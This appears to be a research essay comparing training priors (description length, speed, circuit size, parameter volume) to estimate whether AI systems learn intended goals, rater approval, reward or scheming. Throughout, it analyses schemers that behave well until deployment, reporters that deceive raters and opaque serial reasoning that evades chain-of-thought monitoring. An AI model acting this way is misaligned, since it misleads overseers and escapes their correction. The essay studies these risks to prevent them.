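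The description lengths could still differ if the system stored its concepts in something like a numbered database, with simple concepts first. Pleasure might sit at position 15 and wabi-sabi at position 125,355. Writing those positions takes 4 bits and 17 bits, and the 13-bit difference favors pleasure by odds of 8,192 to 1. Carlsmith puts little trust in this picture because there is no evidence that networks look up their concepts this way.

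His second bound does not depend on how the database is ordered. Suppose the system has 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion, that could serve as goals. Unique 50-bit labels are enough to tell them apart, so an efficient system needs at most 50 bits per pointer on average. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

Carlsmith derived both bounds to estimate how much description length training could save by selecting the simplest goal that motivates scheming instead of the simplest goal that doesn't. He assumed that the non-scheming goal has a pointer of roughly average length. Approval and intended values are both fairly specific targets, so training can't choose the simplest concept from a huge class for either one. Either could have the shorter description.

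The 50-bit bound also applies only to the average description length. If a system gives one favoured concept a one-bit label, the others need 51 bits each. A particular goal can therefore take more than 50 bits to describe, even in an efficient system.

The larger problem is that the importance of these differences, which Carlsmith calls "very small", depends on how training favors simplicity. If simplicity helps only by freeing capacity to earn reward, the route he finds most plausible, a difference of fifty parameters hardly matters. But if simplicity is part of the prior, a 50-bit difference favors the simpler goal by odds of 2^50 to 1, or about 10^15 to 1.

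Even so, 50 bits is far fewer than Christiano's 9,000. Carlsmith assumes that W already contains the target as a concept the system can use, while Christiano assumes that the system has to build the connection to human concepts itself. Carlsmith's assumption seems closer to the truth for a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, because such a model already turns what it represents into English to write anything. A model trained mostly on video or sensor data is closer to Christiano's case.

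The intended goal can also be specified in a way that isn't available to question-answerers. A world model that includes the designers may represent what they want, and a system could point to that just as it could point to what the rater will believe. The two pointers might then have similar lengths. But training constantly requires the system to predict ratings, while it requires a separate representation of the designers' wishes only where the two differ. If W has no such representation, the shortest available pointer is to what people say and reward.

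Pointers to salient concepts could be shorter. Carlsmith notes that concepts that come up often in training might be easier to turn into goals, which would favor both the specified goal and reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that developers can make intended motivations salient, for instance with a document that describes how the model should behave.

Without such an effect, a strict simplicity prior makes odd predictions. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, we would expect training to produce hydrogen-maximising schemers even if every task was about collecting gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of that prediction, partly because he doubts that we can ignore the path training takes. Anyone who uses description length to argue that training will produce approval-seeking should explain why the same prior doesn't favour a goal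 like maximising hydrogen.

### Making the intended read-out pay for itself

Christiano also tried to change the prior so that honest answering would no longer be at a disadvantage. He reasoned that the honest system's description specifies language twice, once in its translation rules and again in its model of humans, who also use language. The approval-seeking system's description needs only the model of humans, which already includes language. Christiano wanted the description to specify language first and then use it to fill in much of the human model.

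His scheme gives one network two read-outs, an honest one and a mimicking one, and samples the network's contents in two stages. The first stage fixes both read-outs and half of the world model, leaving out the facts about how humans answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest at random, repeating until the two read-outs agree on the training set.

*Understanding the two-head strategy for teaching ML* (2022), an explanation of the scheme, gives the effect as a formula. If a is the first stage, b is the second and G is the condition that must hold, then the new prior is

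p_G(a, b) = p(a, b) / p(G | a)

Dividing by a small probability gives a large boost. The less likely a random second stage is to satisfy the condition, the more weight goes to the ones that do. Christiano assumes that a randomly chosen human model uses language correctly with probability 2^(−10,000), the same as a randomly chosen honest read-out. The agreement condition then saves 10,000 bits, exactly what the honest read-out cost:

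| System | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicking read-out alone | no split | no split | N + 1,000 |
| Honest read-out alone | no split | no split | N + 10,000 |
| Both, without the agreement condition | N/2 + 11,000 | N/2 | N + 11,000 |
| Both, with the agreement condition | N/2 + 11,000 | N/2 − 10,000 | N + 1,000 |

The honest read-out saves as much description length as it adds, so the system that contains it is as long as the one that only mimics. Christiano expects this step to do no better than make the two lengths equal, and he relies on corrected labels to favor the honest system. The saving also shrinks if random world models tend to produce competent language users more often than random read-outs do, because agreement is then less surprising.

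In principle, an ordinary description-length prior already includes this trick. A program could list the first-stage bits and then search for a second stage that makes the read-outs agree. It would be about as short as the bottom row of the table, but too slow to be practical, because it would have to repeat the search for every question. Christiano therefore moves the search into training. So the 9,000-bit advantage for approval depends on ruling out programs that are short but take too long to run.

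Hubinger found several ways to break the scheme. They work because any system can reduce its description length by imposing a condition on its second stage, as long as the condition itself is short.

One attack works when part of each training input is predictable from the rest, as the end of a video often is from its beginning. A mimicking system can then put its whole world model in the second stage and require that model to predict one part from the other. Only a very good world model can do this, so the requirement determines most of W, probably including how people use language, yet takes only a few bits to write.

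An honest system could add the same test, but once the test has specified how language works, agreement between the read-outs is no longer surprising and shortens the description by almost nothing. The honest read-out then adds nearly its full length to the description again. Hubinger considers this attack probably the most damaging to Christiano's original version.

He tried to block it by requiring agreement on all possible inputs rather than only those in the dataset. A system could then exploit the test only if it could tell real inputs from impossible ones, which might take as many bits as the world model itself. But no human can answer every possible question, so the new condition has to allow disagreement wherever the human wouldn't understand the question.

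That exception allows what Hubinger calls "humans with rocks for brains". If the second stage contains a human who understands nothing, the exception always applies and the condition always holds. The discount depends on how rare it is for a second stage to satisfy the condition, so it disappears when such human models make this common. This happens even though they would predict the training answers badly. Hubinger calls the problem basically fatal to the revised version, though he thinks a simple definition of "basic facts" that doesn't mention the human might fix it.

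Christiano and colleagues later had a similar problem with a related penalty. A direct translator depends on precise details of its predictor. For example, it might report a diamond when the 38th and 187th variables are equal, so it would produce gibberish if attached to a different predictor. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. They therefore considered penalising reporters that work with many predictors.

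A bad reporter can escape the penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers for all others. This takes few extra bits if the predictor is huge but simple to describe, like a simulation in which many atoms obey the same short laws. As in Hubinger's attacks, the reporter gets the credit meant for honest translation by adding a short condition.

### Where reward-seeking falls

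Christiano's 1,000-bit pointer picks out whatever ends up in the training set. Because this is a record rather than a belief, his figure estimates the description length of reward-seeking at least as directly as that of approval-seeking. The two goals coincide when one person types the answers and software stores them unchanged. Otherwise, their description lengths depend on how training works and what the system has learned about it.

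A rater's belief probably has a shorter description than the reward number that training stores when human raters score everything and the system has learned mainly from human writing. People often write about each other's beliefs, but a model may not directly observe the stored number. To aim at that number, the model must first work out that it exists and how it relates to the rater.

When there are many kinds of grader, the recorded score has a shorter description than a separate goal for each kind. Suppose it takes 25 bits to specify what the rater will believe, 30 bits to specify the recorded score, and 15 bits each for "the tests pass" and "the reward model's output" (all invented numbers). If only people grade the work, approval is 5 bits shorter than the score, so the prior favors approval by 32 to 1. If all three kinds of grader are in use, a system that seeks approval from people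 also needs goals for the two automatic checks. Together these goals take 55 bits, compared with 30 for the score, so the prior favors the score by about 34 million to 1.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly argues that one general motivation that works in every context may take fewer parameters than a collection of specific ones. It adds that people who talk about simplicity usually mean the simplicity of the goal alone, not of all the weights involved in pursuing it. "Get a high score" is short to state, but the system also needs machinery to work out what earns a high score in each new setting. Habits tailored to particular tasks can do without some of that machinery.

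Reward may not have a shorter description than the intended goal, either. In one of Carlsmith's database examples, the specified goal is at position 12,634 and reward on the episode is at position 35,364. Those positions take 14 and 16 bits to write, so a prior based on description length favours the specified goal by 4 to 1. Carlsmith made the positions up, but nothing we know about networks rules out that order. When the designers want something as simple as gold coins, the intended goal might well have the shortest description of the three.

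"The score" can also mean several different targets, each of which has to be specified. For example, the number in a log file can differ from the number that updates the weights. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning, and that several similar goals are plausible for the same reasons. In one of these, the system aims to have its own behaviour selected for deployment. If eight such targets each take the same number of bits to specify, the group is eight times as probable under the prior as any one of them, which is equivalent to a description 3 bits shorter. Anyone estimating the probability of reward-seeking therefore has to state which of the eight they include.

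Reward-seeking goals also differ in scope. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026) distinguishes a system that wants reward in its current episode from one that wants reward for every copy of itself. The two share most of their structure, and the post suggests that changing what the system counts as "itself" might be enough to turn one into the other. That change probably takes few bits to describe, but it could be the difference between a reward-seeker and a schemer, because a system that wants reward for all its copies has a reason to behave well until it is deployed.

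## Comparing the goals by speed, circuit size and depth

A description-length prior gives a program the same weight whether it runs for a second or a century. Real systems can do only a limited amount of computation for each answer, so several researchers have asked whether a prior that penalises computation would reverse the advantage that approval seems to have under a description-length prior.

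People tend to call any prior based on running time, circuit size or circuit depth a speed prior, as Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* does. These priors can rank the same two goals differently.

### Four penalties

The mildest penalty grows with the logarithm of the running time. Leonid Levin's measure Kt adds this logarithm to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = minimum of (length of p + log2 t) over every program p that outputs x in t steps

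Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) turned this into a prior in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* by summing 2^(−length) / t over all those programs. Doubling the running time t reduces a program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A single extra step is equivalent to adding about 1.44/t bits, which is almost nothing for a program that already takes a million steps.

The name "speed prior" comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose version runs all programs in phases. In phase i, a program of length L gets 2^(i−L) steps, so a program that needs t steps first finishes when i is about L + log2 t. The prior multiplies 2^(−i) for the phase by 2^(−L) for the program. Filan and colleagues show that this product is roughly 2^(−2L) / t, so the prior penalizes each bit of length twice.

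A harsher penalty grows linearly with running time. Complexity theorists use a measure of this kind called KT. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) defines the KT of a table of a function's outputs as the smallest possible value of |d| + T, where |d| is the length of a description of the table and T is the time a machine needs to compute any single entry from that description. If each unit of KT halves the prior weight, one extra step of running time reduces the weight as much as one extra bit of description.

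A circuit prior counts logic gates, which are simple operations on one or two inputs. If the smallest circuit for a function f has c(f) gates, the weight of f is 2^(−c(f)), so each gate counts as one bit. This rate is a convention, although in a circuit with a million gates, just specifying which two gates feed into another takes about 40 bits.

A depth prior counts only the gates on the longest path from an input to an output. An extra gate adds one bit to the penalty only if it lengthens that path.

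Two jobs with 1,023 operations each show the difference. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes only ten rounds, because the additions within a round can happen at the same time. In a chain, each operation needs the result of the previous one. Leaving program length aside, and assuming that the machine in the first two rows does one operation at a time, the costs in bits are:

| Penalty | Prior weight | One extra step or gate | Adding 1,024 numbers | Chain of 1,023 operations |
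|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic in time | 2^(−length) / t | 1.44/t | 10 | 10 |
| Linear in time | 2^(−length − t) | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Gates | 2^(−gates) | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Depth | 2^(−depth) | 1 or 0 | 10 | 1,023 |

A system that memorises answers can run quickly but needs many gates. A machine can find an entry in a table of a million answers in about 20 steps, because each step can halve the remaining entries. A straightforward circuit for the same table is also shallow, but it has around a million gates. Hubinger points out that a strong enough penalty on time or depth therefore produces a lookup table of the training data, which is useless on anything new.

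Even a milder speed penalty can favour shortcuts that fail later. In one of Hubinger's examples, a system learns to simulate balls bouncing around a box from data in which each ball hits only its neighbours. The fastest program checks only for collisions between neighbours, so it fails once the balls mix. He concludes that penalties on time or depth also need a simplicity term, which again penalises honest answering for its longer description. A penalty on circuit size doesn't need a separate simplicity term because the number of gates is already a kind of description length.

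### How the shared world model affects each penalty

With description length, the shared world model cancels out of the comparison. It also cancels when each step or gate adds one bit to the penalty, but not when the penalty is logarithmic.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both systems spend 10^12 steps on the world model. The intended answer then takes another 1,000 steps, while predicting the rater takes 100,000. A linear penalty favours the intended goal by 99,000 bits. A logarithmic penalty favours it by

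log2((10^12 + 100,000) / (10^12 + 1,000)) ≈ 0.00000014 bits

Christiano's illustrative figures gave approval a 9,000-bit advantage in description length. Schmidhuber's prior would double that to 18,000 bits, because it counts length twice. A speed prior in the original sense therefore doesn't change the ranking by description length. The heavier penalties could change it, but only if the intended goal takes less computation.

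### Looking up an answer or simulating a person

Christiano and colleagues gave a reason to think the direct translator is faster than the human simulator. In their vault example, the human simulator has to do inference in the whole human model to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up the answer in what the predictor has already computed.

The comparison depends on what the shared world model already contains, as it does with description length. If the model already predicts what the rater will conclude, an approval-seeking system can look that up with just as little computation. A language model has learned to predict what people write, so it may do much of the inference about the rater whatever its goal.

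Reward-seeking needs slightly more computation than approval-seeking when a person does the rating, because the system also has to predict how software will turn the rater's opinion into a score. With an automatic grader, reward-seeking may need far less. For example, if the grader only counts the words in a summary, predicting the score takes far fewer steps than checking the summary against a 300-page report.

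Christiano and colleagues then looked for cases where a penalty on computation would fail. One such case is a very large predictor with, say, 10^13 variables. Answering almost any question may require reading many of them, and even a small operation on each one adds up to a lot of computation. The human model stays the same size, so translation could end up slower than simulation.

That would settle the question if simulating the human took a fixed amount of time. But many real inference problems are too hard to solve exactly, so a simulator can keep improving its answers by using more computation. The translator can reuse inference that the predictor has to do anyway. This benefit may grow with the predictor, which would give the translator a lasting advantage.

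The advantage disappears if the inference about the human is easy on the training set. A simulator could then answer every training question in a fixed time, and a large enough predictor would again make translation slower. Some inference problems are certainly hard, such as reading an encrypted message without the key. But the predictor probably couldn't decrypt the message either, so the translator would get no more questions right than the simulator.

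Developers would therefore need training questions that a person needs a lot of reasoning to answer but that the predictor has already answered in some form. Translation would also have to save more time than any other change to the simulator. The bridge report does not meet the first condition, because a rater who reads the opening pages and believes them takes very little computation to simulate.

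Christiano and colleagues still found this approach more hopeful than a penalty on complexity, because they couldn't rule out a dataset that would make it work. Hubinger is more sceptical, because once the prior includes a simplicity term, the time that translation saves has to make up for its extra description length, which has no limit in the worst case.

He also notes that a trained model might run its own search for a method while it works. The fastest search finds whatever method is easiest to reach, which is likely to be simple rather than fast. Penalizing the model for running slowly could then select for simple methods inside it.

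### Penalising information that arrives late

Christiano and colleagues also considered a "downstream" penalty, which counts all the computation needed to produce every variable a reporter reads. A predictor computes many intermediate variables before it produces its final video. The human simulator needs the video, while the direct translator can use the earlier variables that represent the diamond. In a neural network, applying this penalty would be like attaching a reporter to each layer and preferring the ones attached early.

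The penalty also has to count the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the raw inputs, which add no penalty, and redo the predictor's work without being penalized.

This could help if, for example, the predictor simulates events in order. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond at minute 10, and the screen rips at minute 50. The direct translator can report the theft once the simulation reaches minute 10, but the human simulator needs the simulation to continue until it determines whether the video will show the rip.

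The penalty fails when the human's belief becomes predictable before the fact does. Suppose the robber instead rigs the camera at minute 5 to always show the diamond in place, and plans to steal the diamond at minute 10 only if nobody can notice. At minute 5 the theft is still uncertain, but the human will believe the diamond is safe whether or not it is stolen.

A reporter could save time by stopping as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that the human will think so. It would answer "safe" at minute 5, while the direct translator would have to run until minute 10. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training set, training could favour the bad reporter. Similarly, the opening pages of the bridge report determine what the rater will believe, and the failed cables appear only in an appendix.

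### The circuit distillation prior

In 2022, Hubinger and his collaborator Kate Woolverton tried to improve on a plain circuit prior. Let f⁺ be the direct translator, f⁻ the human simulator and c(·) the number of gates in each. A plain circuit prior favours the direct translator only if

c(f⁺) < c(f⁻)

Nobody knows whether this is true. Hubinger and Woolverton wanted to give the translator credit for depending on the details of its predictor, M. Their circuit distillation prior multiplies four terms:

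p*(f) = p(f) × [f answers correctly] × [f is consistent] × p(M′ = M | f answers correctly using M′)

The first term is the circuit prior, 2^(−c(f)). Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if false. "Correctly" means the answers match the training set, and "consistent" means answers to different inputs fit together. Hubinger and Woolverton assume that the human simulator can pass the consistency check by inventing a coherent story about whatever humans would get wrong.

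The last term is new. It is the probability that a predictor M′ drawn at random from the circuit prior is the real one, M, given that f can use M′ to answer the training questions. This probability is higher for a reporter that works with few predictors.

The chance of drawing M is 2^(−c(M)), and the chance of drawing any predictor that works is roughly the chance of drawing the smallest one. Dividing the first by the second and converting to bits gives the total cost of a reporter that passes both checks:

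c*(f) ≈ c(f) + c(M) − c(smallest M′ that works with f)

Since c(M) is the same for both reporters, only the other two terms affect the comparison. The direct translator does almost none of the work of finding answers, so M′ has to contain everything it looks up, in the same form as in M. The smallest M′ that works is therefore M itself, and the translator gets a discount of c(M). The human simulator gets the camera footage as an input and needs only the predictor's model of the human, H, so its discount is c(H). The translator now wins if

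c(f⁺) − c(M) < c(f⁻) − c(H)

Writing M−H for the part of the predictor outside the human model, we can rearrange this to

c(f⁺) < c(f⁻) + c(M−H)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that M has 10 million gates, H accounts for 1 million of them and the simulator has 5 million. A plain circuit prior favours the translator only if it has fewer than 5 million gates, while the new prior favours it up to 14 million. A translator with 12 million gates would lose by 7 million bits under the plain prior and win by 2 million under the new one.

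Memorising the right predictor defeated the earlier penalty on reporters that work with many predictors, but it doesn't help the human simulator here. Each gate of M that the simulator checks adds one gate to the simulator and only one to the smallest M′ that passes. These increases cancel, and the rest of the checking machinery makes the simulator larger with no offsetting benefit.

The exact prior gives no discount for checking only the size of M′. About 2^c(M) predictors have that size, so passing the check gives almost no evidence that M′ is M. The approximate formula, however, seems to give the full discount of c(M) for this check, which needs almost no gates.

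A more efficient test might identify M from the results of a few of its computations, without checking every gate. If such a test took k gates, the translator would need c(f⁺) < c(f⁻) + k, which is stricter when k is less than c(M−H). Hubinger and Woolverton doubt that such a test exists, because they assume that training picks the simplest M that predicts well, and a simple enough test would itself provide a simpler description of M. They can't completely rule out a test that has few gates but a long description.

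The prior still fails if the predictor is small compared with the translator. In the example above, a translator with 30 million gates loses by 16 million bits even after its discount. Hubinger and Woolverton expect this failure to be much less likely when the prior counts gates than when it measures description length, but they give no argument. One reason to agree is that a physics simulation can have a short description, but its circuit needs gates for every atom.

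They also left open how to implement the prior in real training. The prior assumes a finished predictor with a separate reporter attached, so it doesn't directly apply to an assistant whose knowledge and goal develop together.

### The extra reasoning of a schemer

Carlsmith estimated how much extra computation schemers need. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal, and keep checking whether it can safely stop behaving well. Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. If a schemer spends at least ten of those steps deciding to do well before it starts working for reward, that decision takes about 0.1% of its computation.

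His earlier bound on the savings from a simpler goal was a millionth of the network's parameters, or 0.0001%. He guesses that the loss of speed matters more. But the factor of 1,000 between the two percentages isn't an odds ratio, because one is a share of computation and the other a share of parameters. The computation figure also depends on what counts as a step of reasoning. If one step takes a whole layer, ten steps use 1% of the network.

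Carlsmith says the estimate may not apply to networks that reuse their layers, do the extra reasoning in parallel with other work, or store the conclusion of that reasoning. Hubinger likewise notes that a schemer with memory could store the conclusion and look it up each time. Carlsmith adds that both effects could easily be negligible compared with factors such as when developers stop training.

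This estimate doesn't give odds between approval and intended values. Systems with either goal can start working towards it immediately, without first reasoning that doing well in training would serve a distant goal. Even for schemers, Hubinger no longer thinks a circuit prior would solve the problem, though he once thought it might.

### Networks of fixed size

All these comparisons assume that some functions take more computation than others. But an ordinary neural network does the same number of operations on a given input whatever its weights are. In an exchange with Hubinger, Nora Belrose, who co-wrote *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argued that deep learning searches over the parameters of a circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, so speed priors and circuit priors don't apply to it.

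This is right for the network as a whole, because if two goals run on the same network, a penalty on its total time, gates or depth adds the same amount to both.

Hubinger replied that the analysis is easy to restrict to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does this. Belrose didn't see how this would work and asked for an example. A simple one might be a circuit with room for 1,000 gates. A function that needs 100 of them leaves 900 spare, while a function that needs 110 leaves 890. If each spare gate has two settings that don't affect the output, the first function has 2^900 variants and the second has 2^890. The ten-gate difference gives the first function odds of 2^10 to 1 over the second, even though every circuit takes the same time to run.

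So a preference for fewer gates can persist in a network of fixed size, but only if the unused parts can vary without changing the output. That depends on how weight settings map to functions in real networks. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* made the related point that the most important prior is each function's probability under the distribution from which developers draw the starting weights.

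A fixed network size can also affect how much reward each goal earns. If a network uses some of its layers to simulate the rater, it can't use them to find the failed cables, so its summaries may be slightly worse. The computation each goal requires then changes the likelihood ratio rather than the prior.

Developers could also add a speed penalty on purpose. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* suggests penalising the size of a network that can grow, the average number of computations it performs or an estimate of its depth. But gradient descent works by making small adjustments, and *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* notes that researchers did not know how to vary the size of a running network in small steps.

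### What written reasoning changes

The objection is weaker for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The network runs once for each token (a word or part of a word), so running time depends on how much the model writes. A goal that requires more reasoning can take more time, even though the network stays the same size.

Developers who penalise long answers create a speed penalty that is linear in the number of tokens. In the idealised formula that Shapira and colleagues use, one unit of reward corresponds to 7.2 bits when the optimisation strength β is 5. If each token reduces the reward by 0.001 units, an answer with 1,000 extra tokens loses 7.2 bits. This affects the odds between goals only if one goal needs the extra tokens. An approval-seeking assistant that can guess the rater's opinion without writing anything down avoids the penalty.

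Written reasoning also lets a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, do more steps in sequence. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any circuit of T gates if it writes T steps of reasoning. Filler tokens with no content let a model do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence, according to *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025).

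### Depth as a limit on which functions fit

Depth can rule out a function even when all functions take the same time to run. If a function needs more serial steps than the network can perform, no setting of the network's weights can compute it, so its prior probability is zero however short its description is.

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves an exact depth limit for a simplified kind of transformer on the task of recognising strings with a given number of alternating runs of a's and b's ("aabbba" has three). A transformer of this kind with k layers can do this for k + 2 runs but not for k + 3.

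The experiments mostly matched the theory. With one layer, accuracy was 100% on three runs but 22% on four. With two layers, it was 100% on four runs but 51% on five. With ten layers and twelve runs, accuracy was only 62%, although a perfect solution is possible in theory, so training may fail to find a function even when the network can represent it.

For some harder tasks, a few extra layers make a large difference. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, studied whether a transformer can tell which points in a graph are connected, a task that resembles following a chain of logical steps. They calculated that 32 layers are enough for graphs of up to 128 points and 80 layers for graphs of up to 2.1 billion, so every two extra layers double the size of graph the transformer can handle. Adding width instead of layers is much less effective. On a related task, recognising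 certain patterns in strings, width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the string to make up for the missing layers.

These limits constrain how a system can pursue approval. Suppose a rater spends an hour on a report, and each conclusion depends on the previous one. A network may not have enough layers to follow that reasoning step by step before it writes its first word. It would then have to write the reasoning out or use a shortcut, such as assuming that the rater believes the opening pages. Limited depth makes it hard to simulate a careful rater exactly, but it doesn't rule out approval-seeking. The same limit could rule out the intended goal if translating the world model took too many serial steps.

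Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measured how much serial computation a model can do without writing anything. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through readable text. They count only circuits of limited size, because a huge lookup table can compute any function at low depth.

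The upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 operations for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. Carlsmith's figure of 10,000 serial steps is in the same range. But each operation in these bounds is as simple as one addition or multiplication, so a single step of reasoning probably takes many operations.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that opaque depth has grown slowly in recent years. It cites a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The paper's version of the measure counts written reasoning as a break in the chain even if training has made that reasoning hard to read, so low opaque depth doesn't guarantee that a person can follow it.

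A recurrent network, which passes hidden information from one token to the next, could remove this limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that opaque depth in a standard transformer grows as L(log T + log D), where L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens and D is the number of values in each layer's activations. In a recurrent network, it can grow as (L + T) log D. With 100 layers, 100,000 tokens and 8,192 values, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 3,000 steps for the transformer and 1.3 million for the recurrent network. The recurrent network would have far more steps in which to simulate a careful rater's reasoning without writing any of it down.

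## Comparing the goals by volume in parameter space

A network of fixed size does the same amount of computation whatever its goal, but more of its weight settings may produce one goal than another. Developers usually draw a network's starting weights at random from a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian (a bell curve). The volume prior assigns each function f the probability P(f) that a network with weights drawn this way computes f. "Volume" means a share of probability, so weight settings that the starting distribution rarely produces count for little.

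### Fixed bits and free bits

Suppose a network's weights are a string of D bits, and the network has a certain goal whenever k particular bits take particular values. The other D − k bits are free, so 2^(D−k) of the 2^D settings produce the goal, a share of 2^(−k). Adding spare weights increases D but doesn't change this share. If seeking approval requires 60 bits to take particular values and having the intended values requires 75, the odds are 2^15, or 32,768 to 1, in favour of approval.

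Each fixed bit halves the weight, just as each bit of program length does under a description-length prior. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) explains the connection with a padding argument, in which spare bits act like spare gates in a circuit of fixed size. If all programs of exactly L bits have equal weight and the shortest program for f takes K bits, the other L − K bits can take any values, so f gets at least 2^(−K) of the total weight. The preference for short programs therefore follows from weighting all programs equally and doesn't have to be built into the prior.

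Real weights are numbers rather than bits, so the volume also depends on how precisely each one has to be set. A weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 lands within 0.001 of a target one time in 1,000 (about 10 bits), and within 0.1 of it one time in ten (about 3.3 bits). A goal that needs 100 weights at the finer precision therefore takes about 997 bits, while one that needs 250 weights at the coarser precision takes about 830. The second goal has the larger volume, by a factor of about 2^166, even though it involves more weights.

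Redundancy can also give a longer circuit more volume than a shorter one. Suppose a signal passes through two weights in a row, so that its strength is w1 × w2, and a goal requires a strength below 0.001 in magnitude. A single weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 is that small 0.1% of the time. The product of two such weights is that small about 0.8% of the time, because either weight can shut the signal off, which makes the longer circuit 3 bits more probable.

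Some symmetries of a network make little difference to the odds of one goal over another, because they exist almost everywhere in parameter space and so mostly cancel in the comparison. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections never changes the function. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves the function the same. In the AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician who studies the geometry of learning, agrees that these symmetries would be a boring technicality on their own. He is interested in the symmetries that differ between regions, because they reflect different ways of modelling the data.

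### The simplicity-bias bound

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied a general result about random inputs to neural networks. It puts a ceiling on the probability of each function:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is a computable stand-in for description length, such as a measure of how well a table of the function's outputs compresses. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function, so b cancels when we compare two ceilings. If a = 1, a function that is 30 bits simpler has a ceiling about a billion times higher. If a = 0.8, its ceiling is about 17 million (2^24) times higher.

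The bound requires, among other things, that the rule that turns weights into functions has a short description compared with the functions themselves, and that many weight settings give the same function. Neural networks meet both conditions. The rule's description is short because a few lines of code can define a network with billions of weights.

But a function's volume can be far below its ceiling. A perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights, can't compute XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is on), so XOR has zero volume there even though it is about as simple as functions get. Random draws tend to land on functions close to their ceilings, but we can't infer from this how close any particular function is. This is a serious problem for comparing goals. If two systems each take about a trillion bits to describe and their description lengths differ by 50 bits, their ceilings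 differ by only 50a bits, and either system could fall short of its ceiling by much more.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* lists other gaps in the bound. The bound is rigorous only when it uses true description length rather than a computable stand-in, and only for sufficiently complex functions. It implies that any strong bias will be towards simple functions, but doesn't explain why networks are biased at all. It also depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network, so it may miss differences between architectures.

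### Experiments with Boolean functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the idea on a network small enough to sample. It had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each and could compute almost all of the 2^128 yes-or-no functions of seven binary inputs. They sampled up to 10 billion weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

A simple formula with no adjustable parameters fitted the results, giving the r-th most common function a probability of 1/(r ln 2^128), or about 1/(89r). The most common function would therefore appear in about 1.1% of draws, whereas a uniform choice would give each function a probability of about 3 × 10^(−39). Extended to the rarest functions, the formula gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, although no sample could be large enough to check most of that range. All the common functions had low complexity, and changing the distribution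 of the weights made little difference.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* proves a bias in a simpler case, the perceptron with no threshold term. For a perceptron with seven binary inputs, let t be the number of the 128 possible input combinations that it classifies as "yes". Every value of t from 0 to 127 has probability exactly 1/128, provided that flipping the sign of any weight leaves the distribution of the weights unchanged. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies only their signs. The 128 sign patterns are equally likely, and each gives a different t.

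Only one function has t = 0, so it gets all of the 1/128. Seven functions have t = 1 and share 1/128, so they average 1/896 each. Far more functions have t near 64, so each gets very little. The paper also proves that, in very wide networks, adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias towards lopsided functions.

The perceptron result illustrates the difference between the probability of a single function and the probability of a group of functions, which matters for goals. Individual functions differ enormously in probability, but the groups are equally likely because the groups with less probable functions contain more of them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, showed how much depends on this balance between the probability of each function and the number of functions. They used a ten-layer network with seven binary inputs and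 tanh units. They could weaken its bias towards simplicity by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution. Wide distributions push such a network into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow as they pass through the layers.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. The researchers found something close to this when the standard deviation of the weights was 1. If each extra bit reduced a function's probability by a factor of only 2^0.8, the total probability at each level of complexity would grow by a factor of 2^0.2 per bit, and functions with 50 extra bits would together be 1,024 times as likely.

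The result was similar at a standard deviation of 8. The researchers estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, an advantage of 83 bits. But there were so many complex functions that random draws nearly always produced one.

Training did not remove the difference. The researchers trained both networks on half of the possible inputs, from 1,000 random starts for each target function, and tested them on the other half. On simple targets, the chaotic network made many more errors and usually learned a function more complex than the target. Both networks did badly on very complex targets. Widening the starting distribution also hurt performance on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard image datasets.

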